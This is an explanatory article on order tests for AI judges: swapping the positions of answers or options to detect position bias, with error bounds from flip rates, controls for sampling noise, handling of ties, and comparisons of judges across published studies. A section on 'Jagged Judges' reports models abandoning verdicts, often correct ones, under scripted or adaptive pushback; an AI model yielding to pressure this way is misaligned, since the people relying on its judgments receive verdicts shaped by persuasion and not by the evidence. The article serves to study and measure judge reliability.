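# Order tests for AI judgments: what it shows when reordering irrelevant parts of an input changes the verdict

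## What an order test is and what a changed verdict proves

An order test checks whether a language model gives the same answer when someone rearranges parts of its input whose order should not matter. Suppose a model must choose the better of two replies to a customer. It picks reply A when A comes first and reply B when B comes first, although the wording of the question and both replies is the same. If one reply is better, one of the two choices is wrong.

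A model judge is a language model that decides something about an input, such as which of two answers is better or whether a claim is true. Its decision is the verdict. Developers use model judges to rank other models, train them and fill public leaderboards, because human grading is slow and expensive. The usual way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with an answer key, but often no key exists, or making one costs as much as the human grading the judge was meant to replace. An order test is label-free, meaning it needs no key. It runs the judge again with only the order of the input changed and compares the verdicts. A change in the verdict is called a flip, and a verdict that stays the same in every order is called stable. Some researchers call an order test a permutation invariance test.

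### From slots back to answers

A judge usually replies with a label such as "A" or "first", which refers to an answer's position, so after a swap the same label refers to the other answer. In the example, the judge replied "first" both times, which means its verdict changed. To pick the same answer both times, it would have to reply "first" in one run and "second" in the other.

So the tester translates each label back into the content that was in that position. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* before any analysis of order. With more than two options, the translation reverses the shuffle. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) count an answer of "A" as a vote for whichever option the shuffle had moved to A. A tie doesn't refer to either position, so it should remain a tie after the swap. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which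 has judges compare versions of a response that contains advertising, counts every failure to preserve the required A, B or tie verdict as a swap error. Without the translation, a judge that always answers "A" looks perfectly consistent, while one that chooses the same content in both orders looks inconsistent.

Testing a pair of answers for a flip takes one extra call, since the same pair normally has to be evaluated in both orders, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list April 2026 prices for 21 judges, from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens. At those rates, a second evaluation of a 2,000-token comparison costs between 0.03 cents and 1 cent. Other robustness tests cost more because, unlike reordering, they require new text. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, have a model rewrite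 the material and people review it, and they cut their benchmarks to between ten and sixteen items each.

A list of four options has 24 possible orders and a list of ten has more than 3.6 million, so testers try only a sample. Paruchuri and colleagues found that three orders exposed most, but not all, of the flips that six did. The flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict flips, can rise but not fall as more orders are added. A flip rate of 20% is therefore ambiguous unless the report also gives the number of orders, because a rate for one pair of orders is a different measure from a rate over six.

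### The rule behind the test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Suppose a rule guarantees that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, their true answers y₁, y₂, … stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

If a model's inputs satisfy P but its outputs break Q, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers cannot break Q. Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If it gives a lower number, we can tell that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong without knowing which one or waiting for the tournament.

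An order test is about the simplest kind of consistency check. If two inputs contain the same parts in a different order, and the order is irrelevant, the true answer is the same for both. Fluri and colleagues, who tried consistency checks on chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions, mostly used rules without exceptions so that every violation would be a real mistake, and accepted that such rules find fewer mistakes. One violation is enough to prove that the model is inconsistent, but even a long run of passes is only weak evidence that it is consistent.

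The idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. The tester takes an input that seems to have worked, changes it in a way that has a known effect on the answer, and runs the program again. For example, swapping the start and end points should leave the shortest distance unchanged.

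One of their cases is effectively an order test. A program solves a set of linear equations, and swapping two of the equations must not change the solution. They planted a small bug in the program and gave it three equations, and it returned the correct answer. They report that when they swapped the second and third equations, the program indicated that there was no solution. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the bug, because that answer was correct. Fluri and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of metamorphic testing.

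### How much error a flip proves

The simplest setting has two options, exactly one of them right, and a judge that must choose. If the verdict flips, the judge has picked each option once, so exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. If the verdict is stable, both are right or both are wrong. Write f for the flip rate, w for the share of items on which the judge is wrong in both orders, and e for the error rate averaged over the two orders. Then

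e = f/2 + w

and since w cannot be negative, e is at least f/2.

Suppose 100 pairs produce 30 flips. The judge has returned 200 verdicts, and 30 of them must be wrong, one from each flipped pair, so its error rate is at least 15%. The count doesn't show which 30 are wrong, or how many of the verdicts on the other 70 pairs are also wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 15%, if the judge got all of those pairs right, to 85%, if it got them all wrong.

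*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) proves the same identity for any collection of binary classifiers: the rate at which two of them err together equals their average error minus half their disagreement rate. An order test treats one judge in two orders as two classifiers. Someone with a labelled sample, and so an estimate of e, can also subtract half the flip rate from e to estimate the share of all cases where the verdict is stable but wrong.

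If a judge's verdict flips on 30% of pairs, the plain bound of at least 15% error is the one to use. A judge could flip on 30 of 100 pairs and get the other 70 right in both orders, which is an error rate of exactly 15% across the two orders. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) derives a stronger bound from the disagreement between two classifiers, which would give at least 18% here. That bound doesn't apply to order tests because it requires the classifiers to be independent draws from one training procedure, and two runs of the same judge are not.

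The bound also applies to the average error rate across the two orders. All 30 wrong verdicts might have come from the second order, in which case they would not affect a developer who uses only the first. The flips do show that at least one of the orders has an error rate of 15% or more, and that a developer who picks the order by coin toss should expect an error rate of at least 15%.

With n orders the argument runs on counting. Only one option is right, so the right verdicts on an item cannot outnumber the commonest verdict. If six orders yield four votes for one option and one each for two others, at most four of the six verdicts are right and at least two are wrong. Averaged over items:

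e ≥ 1 − (average share of the commonest verdict)

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives a coarser version of the bound for multiple-choice questions. Each question with K options is shown in K orders, so that every option appears once in every position. If the answer flips, at least one of the K answers is wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the average error. For two options this is the bound above, but for more it can prove fewer errors than the full count. Suppose 40 of 100 four-option questions flip, half splitting three to one and half two to two. The coarse version proves 40 wrong answers in 400, or 10%, while the full count proves 60, or 15%.

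These results don't show whether the judge is right on items where its verdict stays the same. Madani and colleagues write that disagreement "provides only lower bounds on error", and their extreme case is a learner that gives a constant output. How such a learner does on an order test depends on the format. A judge that always picks the first of two answers flips on every pair, so the bound proves an error rate of 50%, which is the judge's actual rate, but a judge that calls every claim true regardless of the order of the evidence never flips and passes perfectly. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares ways of averaging a judge's outputs over several orders, warns that lower disagreement across orders does not certify accuracy.

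### Ties and questions without a right answer

Many judges may also declare a tie. If exactly one of the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) is correct, two different verdicts still include at least one mistake, so the error rate is still at least half the flip rate. But both verdicts can now be wrong, as when the two answers are equally good and the judge picks each of them once. The lower bound then counts only one of the two errors.

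The gap can be large. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, so that a tie was the correct verdict by construction, and showed each pair in both orders to three open-weight models from 2024 at temperature 0. (Temperature is the setting for how much randomness goes into a model's output.) Their counts, published in June 2026, allow a comparison of the floor with the error rate by the paper's own standard:

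| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same slot won twice | Tie in one order only | Floor from flips | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 28% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 22% | 26% |

For the largest model, the floor is close to the actual error. For Qwen2.5-14B, it misses most of the error, partly because in 27 pairs the model chose the same answer in both orders when it should have chosen neither. An order test cannot detect an unjustified preference that stays the same when the order changes.

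If the tester treats a tie as an abstention, neither right nor wrong, then a tie in one order and a choice in the other does not prove an error. Only full reversals then count towards the floor, which reduces the evidence for Qwen2.5-32B from 26 flips to 5. Anyone who reports a flip rate that includes ties has to say whether they count as abstentions.

Some questions have no right answer, such as which of two equally good replies is better, or which of two styles is better when sensible people differ. A flip on such a question still shows that order or chance decided the verdict, but it doesn't prove an error, because neither choice was wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) addresses this problem for two separate judges who grade the same work. If they disagree, no possible answer key makes both of them perfect. At least one judge is therefore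 wrong if a key exists, and the test itself is flawed if none does. Agreement doesn't show that either judge is right, since they may share a mistake. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares such alarms to smoke alarms, which don't identify what caused the smoke or how to put out the fire.

### Separating order from randomness

A language model usually draws its output partly at random, so a judge may return different verdicts on an identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two judges compare answers to 80 prompts, ten times in each order, with nothing changed between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same verdict all ten times on 82% of the items in one order and 76% in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5% in both orders. Some apparent order effects will therefore be noise, and the tester cannot always eliminate it.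 Paruchuri and colleagues omitted the temperature setting, which controls randomness, for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models because their interfaces reject it.

If a question has one right answer and a judge gives two different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, whether order or chance produced the difference. Showing that the order caused the change requires a control, which is to run the identical input again in the same order and count how often the verdict changes. If 30 in 100 verdicts change after a swap and 8 in 100 change on a plain repeat, about 22 percentage points can be attributed to the order.

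Paruchuri and colleagues run Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on six different orders, then on the original order six times, and subtract the second flip rate from the first. The number of runs needs to match because an item has more chances to change in six runs than in two. They treat the difference as an estimate of the excess flip rate and do not classify individual flips as caused by order or by noise. Where noise dominates, the difference can be negative. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use the same method for judges that read a safety policy. They change the policy's wording, and their baseline is the share of disagreeing pairs among three identical runs at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues add the precaution of turning off response caching, since a repeated run may otherwise return the stored first answer.

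Without the control, figures are hard to interpret. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The paper presents this as run-to-run noise, but it also randomised which answer came first in each trial. In that design, a judge with no randomness that always chose the first answer shown would appear to prefer each answer about half the time. The pairs were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so in many of them neither answer may have been better.

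Repeating the same input can't replace swapping the order either. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always favours the first position would give the same verdict on every run, yet be as biased as possible.

### The premise

Every order test assumes that the order carries no information. When it does carry some, the inputs still satisfy P but Q no longer follows, and a changed verdict may be correct. Chen and colleagues note that their route-finder test, which compares the trip from x to y with the trip from y to x, works only if no street is one-way. Similarly, shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question can change what "both of the above" refers to.

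Items that refer to a picture by its position can make up most of a test set. Before shuffling the pictures in multi-image questions, Paruchuri and colleagues removed items whose question or answer options did this. They removed 5 of 200 items from MedFrameQA, a medical set, and 52 of 70 from Mantis-Eval. Had those 52 stayed in, the test would have counted a model as unstable for correctly applying "the second image" to whichever picture was now second.

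## Swapping two answers in front of an AI judge

The order test became routine for language models in 2023, when researchers began using strong chatbots to grade other chatbots. That year Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. A judge model reads two chatbots' answers to a question and picks the better one. GPT-4's verdicts agreed well with human preferences overall, but Zheng and colleagues found that judges also favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. To address the position bias, they compared each pair in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that they counted a pair as a tie if the swap changed the winner.

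Counting a flip as a tie gives each answer half a win, which is the same as averaging the two verdicts. This stops a chatbot from gaining by going first, but it doesn't help the judge tell the answers apart, so every contest would be a tie if the judge always picked the first answer.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), which Peiyi Wang and colleagues first circulated in 2023, showed that a ranking can be badly wrong without the swap. ChatGPT judged its own answers to 80 questions against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. By changing only the order of the answers, the researchers could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of the 80 questions. They also labelled the outcomes by hand and found that correcting for position brought the judge's verdicts closer to the human labels.

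The order of the answers can determine which chatbot wins. Suppose that over 100 questions a judge prefers chatbot X in both orders on 40, chatbot Y in both orders on 30, and whichever answer comes first on the other 30. X wins 70 to 30 if its answer always goes first, but Y wins 60 to 40 if Y's does. If the 30 questions where the verdict flips are counted as ties, worth half a win to each chatbot, X wins 55 to 45.

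### Consistency and fairness

Shi and colleagues report two numbers for each judge, because a flip rate alone doesn't show whether the judge favours one position, or which one. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders, so it is 100% minus the flip rate. Preference fairness shows which position the flips favour. It runs from −1, when the first answer always wins, to +1, when the second always does, and is 0 when the flips are balanced.

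Their formula for preference fairness looks complicated, but for two options it simplifies. Let p be the share of all pairs on which the first position wins twice, and r the share on which the second position wins twice. Then

preference fairness = r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = r − p

while the flip rate is r + p. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo flipped on 25% of pairs with a fairness score of 0.02, so its flips went about equally in both directions. Claude 3 Opus flipped on 30% with a score of 0.22. That means the second position won twice on about 26% of pairs, and the first on only about 4%.

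Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges, all from 2024 or earlier, on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a software-development benchmark. At temperature 1, three repeats in the same order mostly gave the same verdict. For the most capable judges, the most common verdict made up at least 95% of the repeats, so chance cannot explain flip rates of around 20%. A judge's preference for the first or second answer could change between benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was balanced on MT-Bench (0.01) but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench (0.22), while GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean towards the first. A correction for position that a developer fits on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

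Flips were most frequent when the two answers were close in quality. The length of the question and answers mattered very little, although results varied by judge and task. Shi and colleagues measured closeness by a chatbot's win rate against a fixed opponent, and the further that rate was from 50%, the more consistent the verdicts were. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because a flip counts as half a win, so a chatbot whose comparisons all flip has a win rate of exactly 50%, however good its answers are. But Shi and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that conflicting verdicts were rarer when the judge's scores for the two answers were further apart, a result that doesn't have this problem.

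Longer lists caused more flips, especially for weaker judges. Each judge saw three answers in three orders, so that each answer appeared once in every position. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the same winner every time on only 34% of these lists, compared with 70% of pairs. GPT-4o's rate fell from 76% to 68%. Some of the drop is expected, because a third order gives the verdict another chance to change.

### How a judge can be repeatable and biased

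Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in March and April 2026, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature to 0 and switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on. For 17 of the judges they measured both same-order repeats and swaps, on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. These are some of the results:

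| Judge | Verdicts matching the judge's own majority over repeats, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
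| Mean of 17 judges | 96.9% | 9.9% | 17.3% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, but it also had the highest flip rate. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox. Their main examples are Qwen 3 8B, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0.988 and 0.125. The reliability figure is Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so 0.992 does not mean that the model gave the same verdict 99.2% of the time.

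The flip rates are safer evidence than the bias figure, which is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues define bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins, over both orders. If the judge must choose, a pair with the same winner in both orders adds one win to each position. Only flips can then move the share away from 50%, so the bias can be at most half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B that maximum would be about 0.09, but the published figure is twice as high. Ties could explain the gap, because they don't count as wins for the first answer, and frequent ties pull the share below 50% even if the judge treats both positions alike.

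The paradox has a simple explanation. Let the judge's margin, m, be how strongly it favours answer X over answer Y on content alone, and let b be the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. The judge picks X if m + b is above zero when X comes first, or if m − b is above zero when Y comes first. The two verdicts therefore differ whenever m is smaller in size than b. Repeating the same order leaves the sum unchanged, so the verdict stays the same.

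Suppose X and Y are equally good, so that m is zero. With X first, the total is b plus a little random variation. If b is large, that variation won't push the total below zero, so the judge will pick X on every repeat. After the swap, it will pick Y on every repeat. Repeats without the swap would make the judge seem confident in X, even though its consistency comes from position.

By this standard, most of Qwen 3 8B's flips must be due to order. If only 0.5% of its verdicts differ from its usual verdict on the same pair, two identical runs can disagree on at most about 1% of pairs, compared with 18.9% after a swap. For GPT-4o-mini, the limit is about 5%, compared with 12.7% after a swap.

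Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports rates of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1. These can't serve as the same-order baseline, because the order of the answers varied at random between trials. At temperature 0 the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small computational variations on the provider's side, but position bias would have the same effect. On one question at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts split evenly, as they might if the model chose by position alone.

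### Near-identical answers

Flip rates are much higher in tests where the two answers are almost the same. In a thread on X on April 21, Lech Mazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of one story, in both orders. The median model flipped on 45% of "decisive" pairs, presumably those where it named a winner both times. GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66%.

That 66% is evidence of position bias even without same-order repeats. If order has no effect, a judge picks version X with the same probability s in both runs, so the two verdicts differ with probability 2s(1 − s). This is at most 50%, the value for a judge that tosses a coin. GPT-5.4's rate is well above 50%, which means it tended to pick the same position twice. The median of 45% could result from chance alone, position bias, or a mixture of both.

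The pairs in *LLMAdBench*, from September 2026, are even more alike. Both versions have the same conversation, answer and advertisement, apart from small changes that help the advertisement fit in. They differ in whether the advertisement appears before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Eight judges compared the versions on six questions, including which reads more naturally and which they prefer overall. Swapping the order of the two versions changed 31.4% of verdicts on average, including changes to or from a tie. The lowest rate for any judge was 24.4%.

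Close pairs flip more because a verdict flips when the margin is smaller than the advantage of position. The flip rate is therefore the share of pairs in the test set with margins that small. For example, a judge with a position advantage of 1 flips on 10% of pairs if the margins are spread evenly between −10 and 10. If they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the same judge flips on 50%.

Three judges appear in several of these studies, and their rates differ as this account predicts:

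| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | *LLMAdBench* | Mazur's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | at least 24.4% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | at least 24.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | at least 24.4% | – |

The studies also differ in their prompts, settings and handling of ties, so closeness may not account for the whole difference. A judge with a flip rate of 4% on one test set is not necessarily better than one with 30% on another. To compare two judges, a developer needs to run both on the same pairs, preferably pairs like those the chosen judge will later decide.

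A high flip rate on near-identical answers may also do little harm. If two edits of a story are equally good, it hardly matters which wins, as long as the order is random. Flips matter more in *LLMAdBench*, where people did have a preference. Two random halves of the human data gave nearly the same ranking of the four placements. The judges' stable preferences could be wrong as well. After correction for order, Claude Opus 4.6 gave placement at the end a score of 0.846 for labelled advertisements, on a scale where the four placements' scores add up to 1. The human score was 0.364, a difference that an order test would not reveal.

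Like raw flip rates, statistics borrowed from educational testing depend on the test set as well as on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, measures how far the items on a checklist agree in ranking the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge, which got 4.72% of the items wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that value isn't a sign of a mediocre judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu proposes reporting the coefficient for the correct verdicts next to the one for the judge, but that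 requires an answer key.

### Whether stronger judges flip less

On the same test set, more accurate judges usually flip less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs built to mislead judges. The flip rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for four releases of MiniMax's M2 series. The correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because a judge's error rate can't be lower than half its flip rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time, for example, can't flip on more than 20% of pairs.

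Newer releases sometimes flip more often than older ones. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the four, had the highest flip rate, 14.7%. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 flipped less often than GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench (10.5% against 18.1%) but more often on MT-Bench (11.4% against 7.8%).

Difficulty also affects weak and strong judges differently. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B flipped roughly three times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often. On JudgeBench, where judges must pick the correct answer, Opus and Gemini agreed with the labels about 96% of the time, so most of these pairs probably had wide margins for them. The two weaker judges agreed only about two thirds of the time. A pair can therefore be close for one judge and clear for another.

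In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five newer models in October 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Claude 5.5. They measured how often swapping the answers in 439 pairs changed the verdict, then subtracted how often the verdict changed when they sent the same prompt again. The swap itself changed hardly any verdicts. However, each pair consisted of a preferred and a rejected answer from data made for training chatbots, so many pairs probably had a clear winner, and the result doesn't show how the same judges would do on two edits of one story.

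The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight changed verdicts after a swap, although they were more consistent than the 2026 language models when the prompt stayed the same. This is another example of the consistency–bias paradox. Perplexity and Cloudflare built some of these models on Qwen3.8-27B, which rarely changed its verdict after a swap when it judged as an ordinary language model, writing a short explanation first. Either the missing explanation or the extra training could account for the difference. The probabilities also fit the account based on margins, because most of the study's bias tests, of which the swap was one, mainly reversed verdicts that the model had been unsure of.

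Cheaper judges can differ greatly on identical material. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a strong preference for the second of two summaries, GPT-4o-mini a moderate one and DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost none. Of the 908 comparisons that *BayesJudge* classed as affected by order for Claude Haiku 4.5, whichever summary came second won both times in 794, and whichever came first won both times in one. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer instead, but acknowledges that the model may have been favouring answers from its own family.

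Telling a judge to ignore position doesn't reliably help. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a prompt that told the model to avoid position bias. With one style of option labels, the instruction raised the model's preference for the second option by more than five percentage points. The effect differed with other labels. Training a judge to resist position bias has shown more promise, but a developer who can't retrain the judge still has to run each comparison in both orders.

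### Argument and pressure

A judge that passes an order test may still change its verdict when someone disagrees with it. *Jagged Judges*, a Meta study from August 2026, compared these two kinds of stability in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 14 judging tasks included deciding whether a reply was safe and whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, which raised the rates of changed verdicts, at least under mild and moderate pressure.

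Three mechanical tests repeated the prompt, added a random string to it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments, none of which added new information. The swap reordered arguments about a single item, not two competing answers. Averaged over the three tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The researchers then challenged the first verdict over ten turns of conversation by asking whether the judge was sure, giving a counterargument, citing an expert, or claiming that three reviewers all disagreed. Depending on the model, 25% to 71% of verdicts changed. When another language model wrote each challenge in response to the judge's last reply, 62% to 91% changed.

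The mechanical tests did not predict which models would keep their verdicts when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable of the nine models on those tests, at 2%, but it was the fourth easiest to persuade, changing 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least stable on the mechanical tests, at 9%, yet it kept its verdict more often than any other model when challenged. Position bias and a tendency to change verdicts in conversation seem to be largely separate traits.

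The order test was somewhat more informative for individual items. Items whose verdict stayed the same when the arguments were reordered also tended to keep that verdict under pressure, with an average correlation of 0.37 in magnitude. Consistency across same-order repeats was a slightly better predictor, at 0.42, and the best was how many of the nine judges initially agreed on the item, at 0.59. A developer who wants to find fragile verdicts would therefore learn more from asking several different models than from reordering the input for one, though at a higher cost.

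A change of verdict under pressure also differs from a flip because a counterargument may contain a good reason to reconsider, whereas an order swap adds nothing to the input. Where the items had known labels, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pressure went from right to wrong, or at least away from the label, as did 70% of those with the adaptive persuader. The study concludes that pressure does more harm than good. The figures for scripted pressure are less damning than they look, because a judge that is initially right on 60% of yes-or-no items and then reverses verdicts at random will also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction.

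Most AI judges return one verdict and never receive a reply, and *Jagged Judges* accepts that the mechanical tests are the most relevant for them. Persuasion becomes a practical problem when the affected party can respond, as in an automated appeal against a content-moderation decision, where the reply may come from another language model.

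## Whether a changed verdict is more often a wrong one

A flip proves that one of the two verdicts is wrong. A developer who has to act on thousands of verdicts usually also wants to know whether the verdicts that flip are less reliable than those that don't. If they are, the developer can run every comparison in both orders, keep the stable verdicts and send the rest to a person.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (October 2026) reports results for four small open-weight judges, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each judge compared the same 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench in both orders. In the first order, the judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap, but only 47% to 51% of those where it changed. Randomness is unlikely to explain the changes, because on a sample of 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts for any judge,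 while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47.

The lower figure, accuracy on flipping pairs, is near one half because of arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that judges guess on hard pairs. If each pair has one right answer, exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipping pair is right, so a judge that is right on 47% of its flipping pairs in the first order must be right on the other 53% in the second. The average across the two orders is 50% for any judge. Accuracy in a single order can be far from 50% only if the right answers to those pairs appear more often in one position than the other. Accuracy on stable pairs has no such constraint, so it is the figure that matters.

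### What discarding the flips gains

Let f be the flip rate and s the accuracy on stable pairs. Over both orders, the judge's accuracy is

(1 − f)s + f/2

If the developer discards the flipping pairs, the accuracy on what remains is s. The gain is the difference:

s − (1 − f)s − f/2 = f(s − ½)

Suppose f is 0.4 and s is 0.65. Of 100 pairs, 60 are stable, and the judge gets 39 of them right. It also gets half of the other 40 right, which adds 20, so its accuracy is 59%. Discarding the flips raises accuracy to 65%, a gain of six percentage points, but leaves 40 pairs without a verdict. With the flip rates and stable accuracies of the four judges above, the gain must be between 3 and 10 points.

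Discarding the flips lowers accuracy if s is below one half, as it might be on a test built to mislead judges. When f and s are both 0.4, accuracy falls from 44% over both orders to 40%.

A flip is a much clearer warning of error from a strong judge than from a weak one, but strong judges flip less often. Norman and colleagues measured a flip rate of 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, and about 96% agreement with the labels. If 96% is its accuracy over both orders, its stable verdicts are right about 97% of the time, and a flipped verdict is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as a stable one (50% against 3%). Yet discarding the flips would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, and nearly three quarters of the errors would remain.

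### The margin behind a flip

As in the consistency–bias paradox, a verdict flips when the judge's margin m is smaller in size than b, the advantage it gives to the first position. It helps to measure both in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing an answer divided by the probability of not choosing it. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to 73% and 3 to 95%. The judge's log-odds for answer A are then

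m + b when A comes first, and m − b when A comes second

In the table, b is 1 and A is the right answer:

| Margin m | Log-odds for A, A first | Log-odds for A, A second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 (80%) | −0.6 (35%) | Flip |
| 2 | 3 (95%) | 1 (73%) | Stable and right |
| −2 | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) | Stable and wrong |

In the last two rows, the judge has a clear preference that survives the swap. It prefers the right option in one row and the wrong option in the other, but only someone who knows that A is right can tell which is which. So a flip means that the choice was close for this particular judge, and a stable verdict means that the margin was large, whether or not the preferred option is right.

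If a judge grades how much better one answer is, two runs, one in each order, are enough to estimate both its preference for the content and its position bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores each verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the answer in the first position. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the content preference but not of the position bias, so half the difference between the two scores estimates the content preference and half their sum estimates the position bias. If the scores are +2 and then +1, the judge chose the first position both times, and the content preference is 0.5 and the position bias 1.5. Over 500 comparisons with a fixed reference answer, a DeepSeek judge preferred the reference by 0.52 on average and leaned towards the second position by 0.33.

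The method becomes inaccurate near the ends of the scale. A content preference of 2 and a position bias of 1 should give +3 in the first order, but the judge can't go above +2. After the swap it gives −1. The formulas then return a preference of 1.5 instead of 2 and a bias of 0.5 instead of 1.

*BayesJudge* estimates the bias toward the second summary at about 0.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If those numbers are log-odds, Haiku would pick the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time.

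### Position matters more when the judge knows less

If the margin model is right, removing information a judge needs should make position matter more, because the margins shrink. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested this on 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions. Five models from 2024 and 2025 chose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one, first with the passage that contained the answer and then without it.

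| Model | Passage given: right answer first / second | Passage removed: right answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% |

The gap between the two orders widened for all five models, by a factor of three to eleven. Part of Llama's gap may come from the format of its replies. Without the passage, it gave 2,026 unusable replies when the right answer came second and 507 when it came first.

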